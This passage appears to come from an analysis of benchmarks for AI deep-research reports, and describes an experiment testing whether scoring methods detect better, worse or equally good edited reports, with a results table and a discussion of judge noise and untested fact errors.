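In another experiment, Wu and colleagues took one report for each of the 40 tasks and had a model make three new versions, one better, one worse and one about equally good. People approved the plans for the edits and confirmed the results. A scoring method passed if it gave the better version a higher score than the original, the worse one a lower score and the third nearly the same score.

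| Scoring method | Better | Worse | Equally good | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own method | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 | 36% |
| DeepResearch Bench's method on all tasks | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 41% |
| CompareDR's method | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 65% |

The benchmarks' own methods barely beat guessing, which would give about 33%. Wu and colleagues chose how much change counts as "nearly the same" separately for each method, using the same reports they tested the methods on, which makes all the results slightly too good.

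However, the edits were unusually hard for these benchmarks to detect because they mostly changed the analysis, caveats and presentation, and kept the facts and topics. A rubric that mainly checks recall should give nearly the same score before and after such edits. More worryingly, scores moved noticeably in 33 of the 39 cases where people saw no change in quality, so the judge must have graded largely the same content differently. This noise averages out over a hundred tasks, but it makes a single report's score a poor guide to whether an edit improved the report.

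The experiment didn't test the opposite case, where an edit makes a fact wrong but leaves the style alone. A self-contained criterion should catch that error if it covers the fact, while a person comparing two polished reports could easily miss it. The 80 pairs offer some support for this. CompareDR's method checks some claims against outside sources, and these checks changed individual scores, but the method agreed with the reviewer on 69 pairs with or without them. Perhaps the checks were too few to matter, or the reviewer's choices didn't depend on whether those claims were true. A human comparison would better test DeepResearch Bench II's main purpose if the reviewers had time to check the facts, or if the researchers had inserted false claims.
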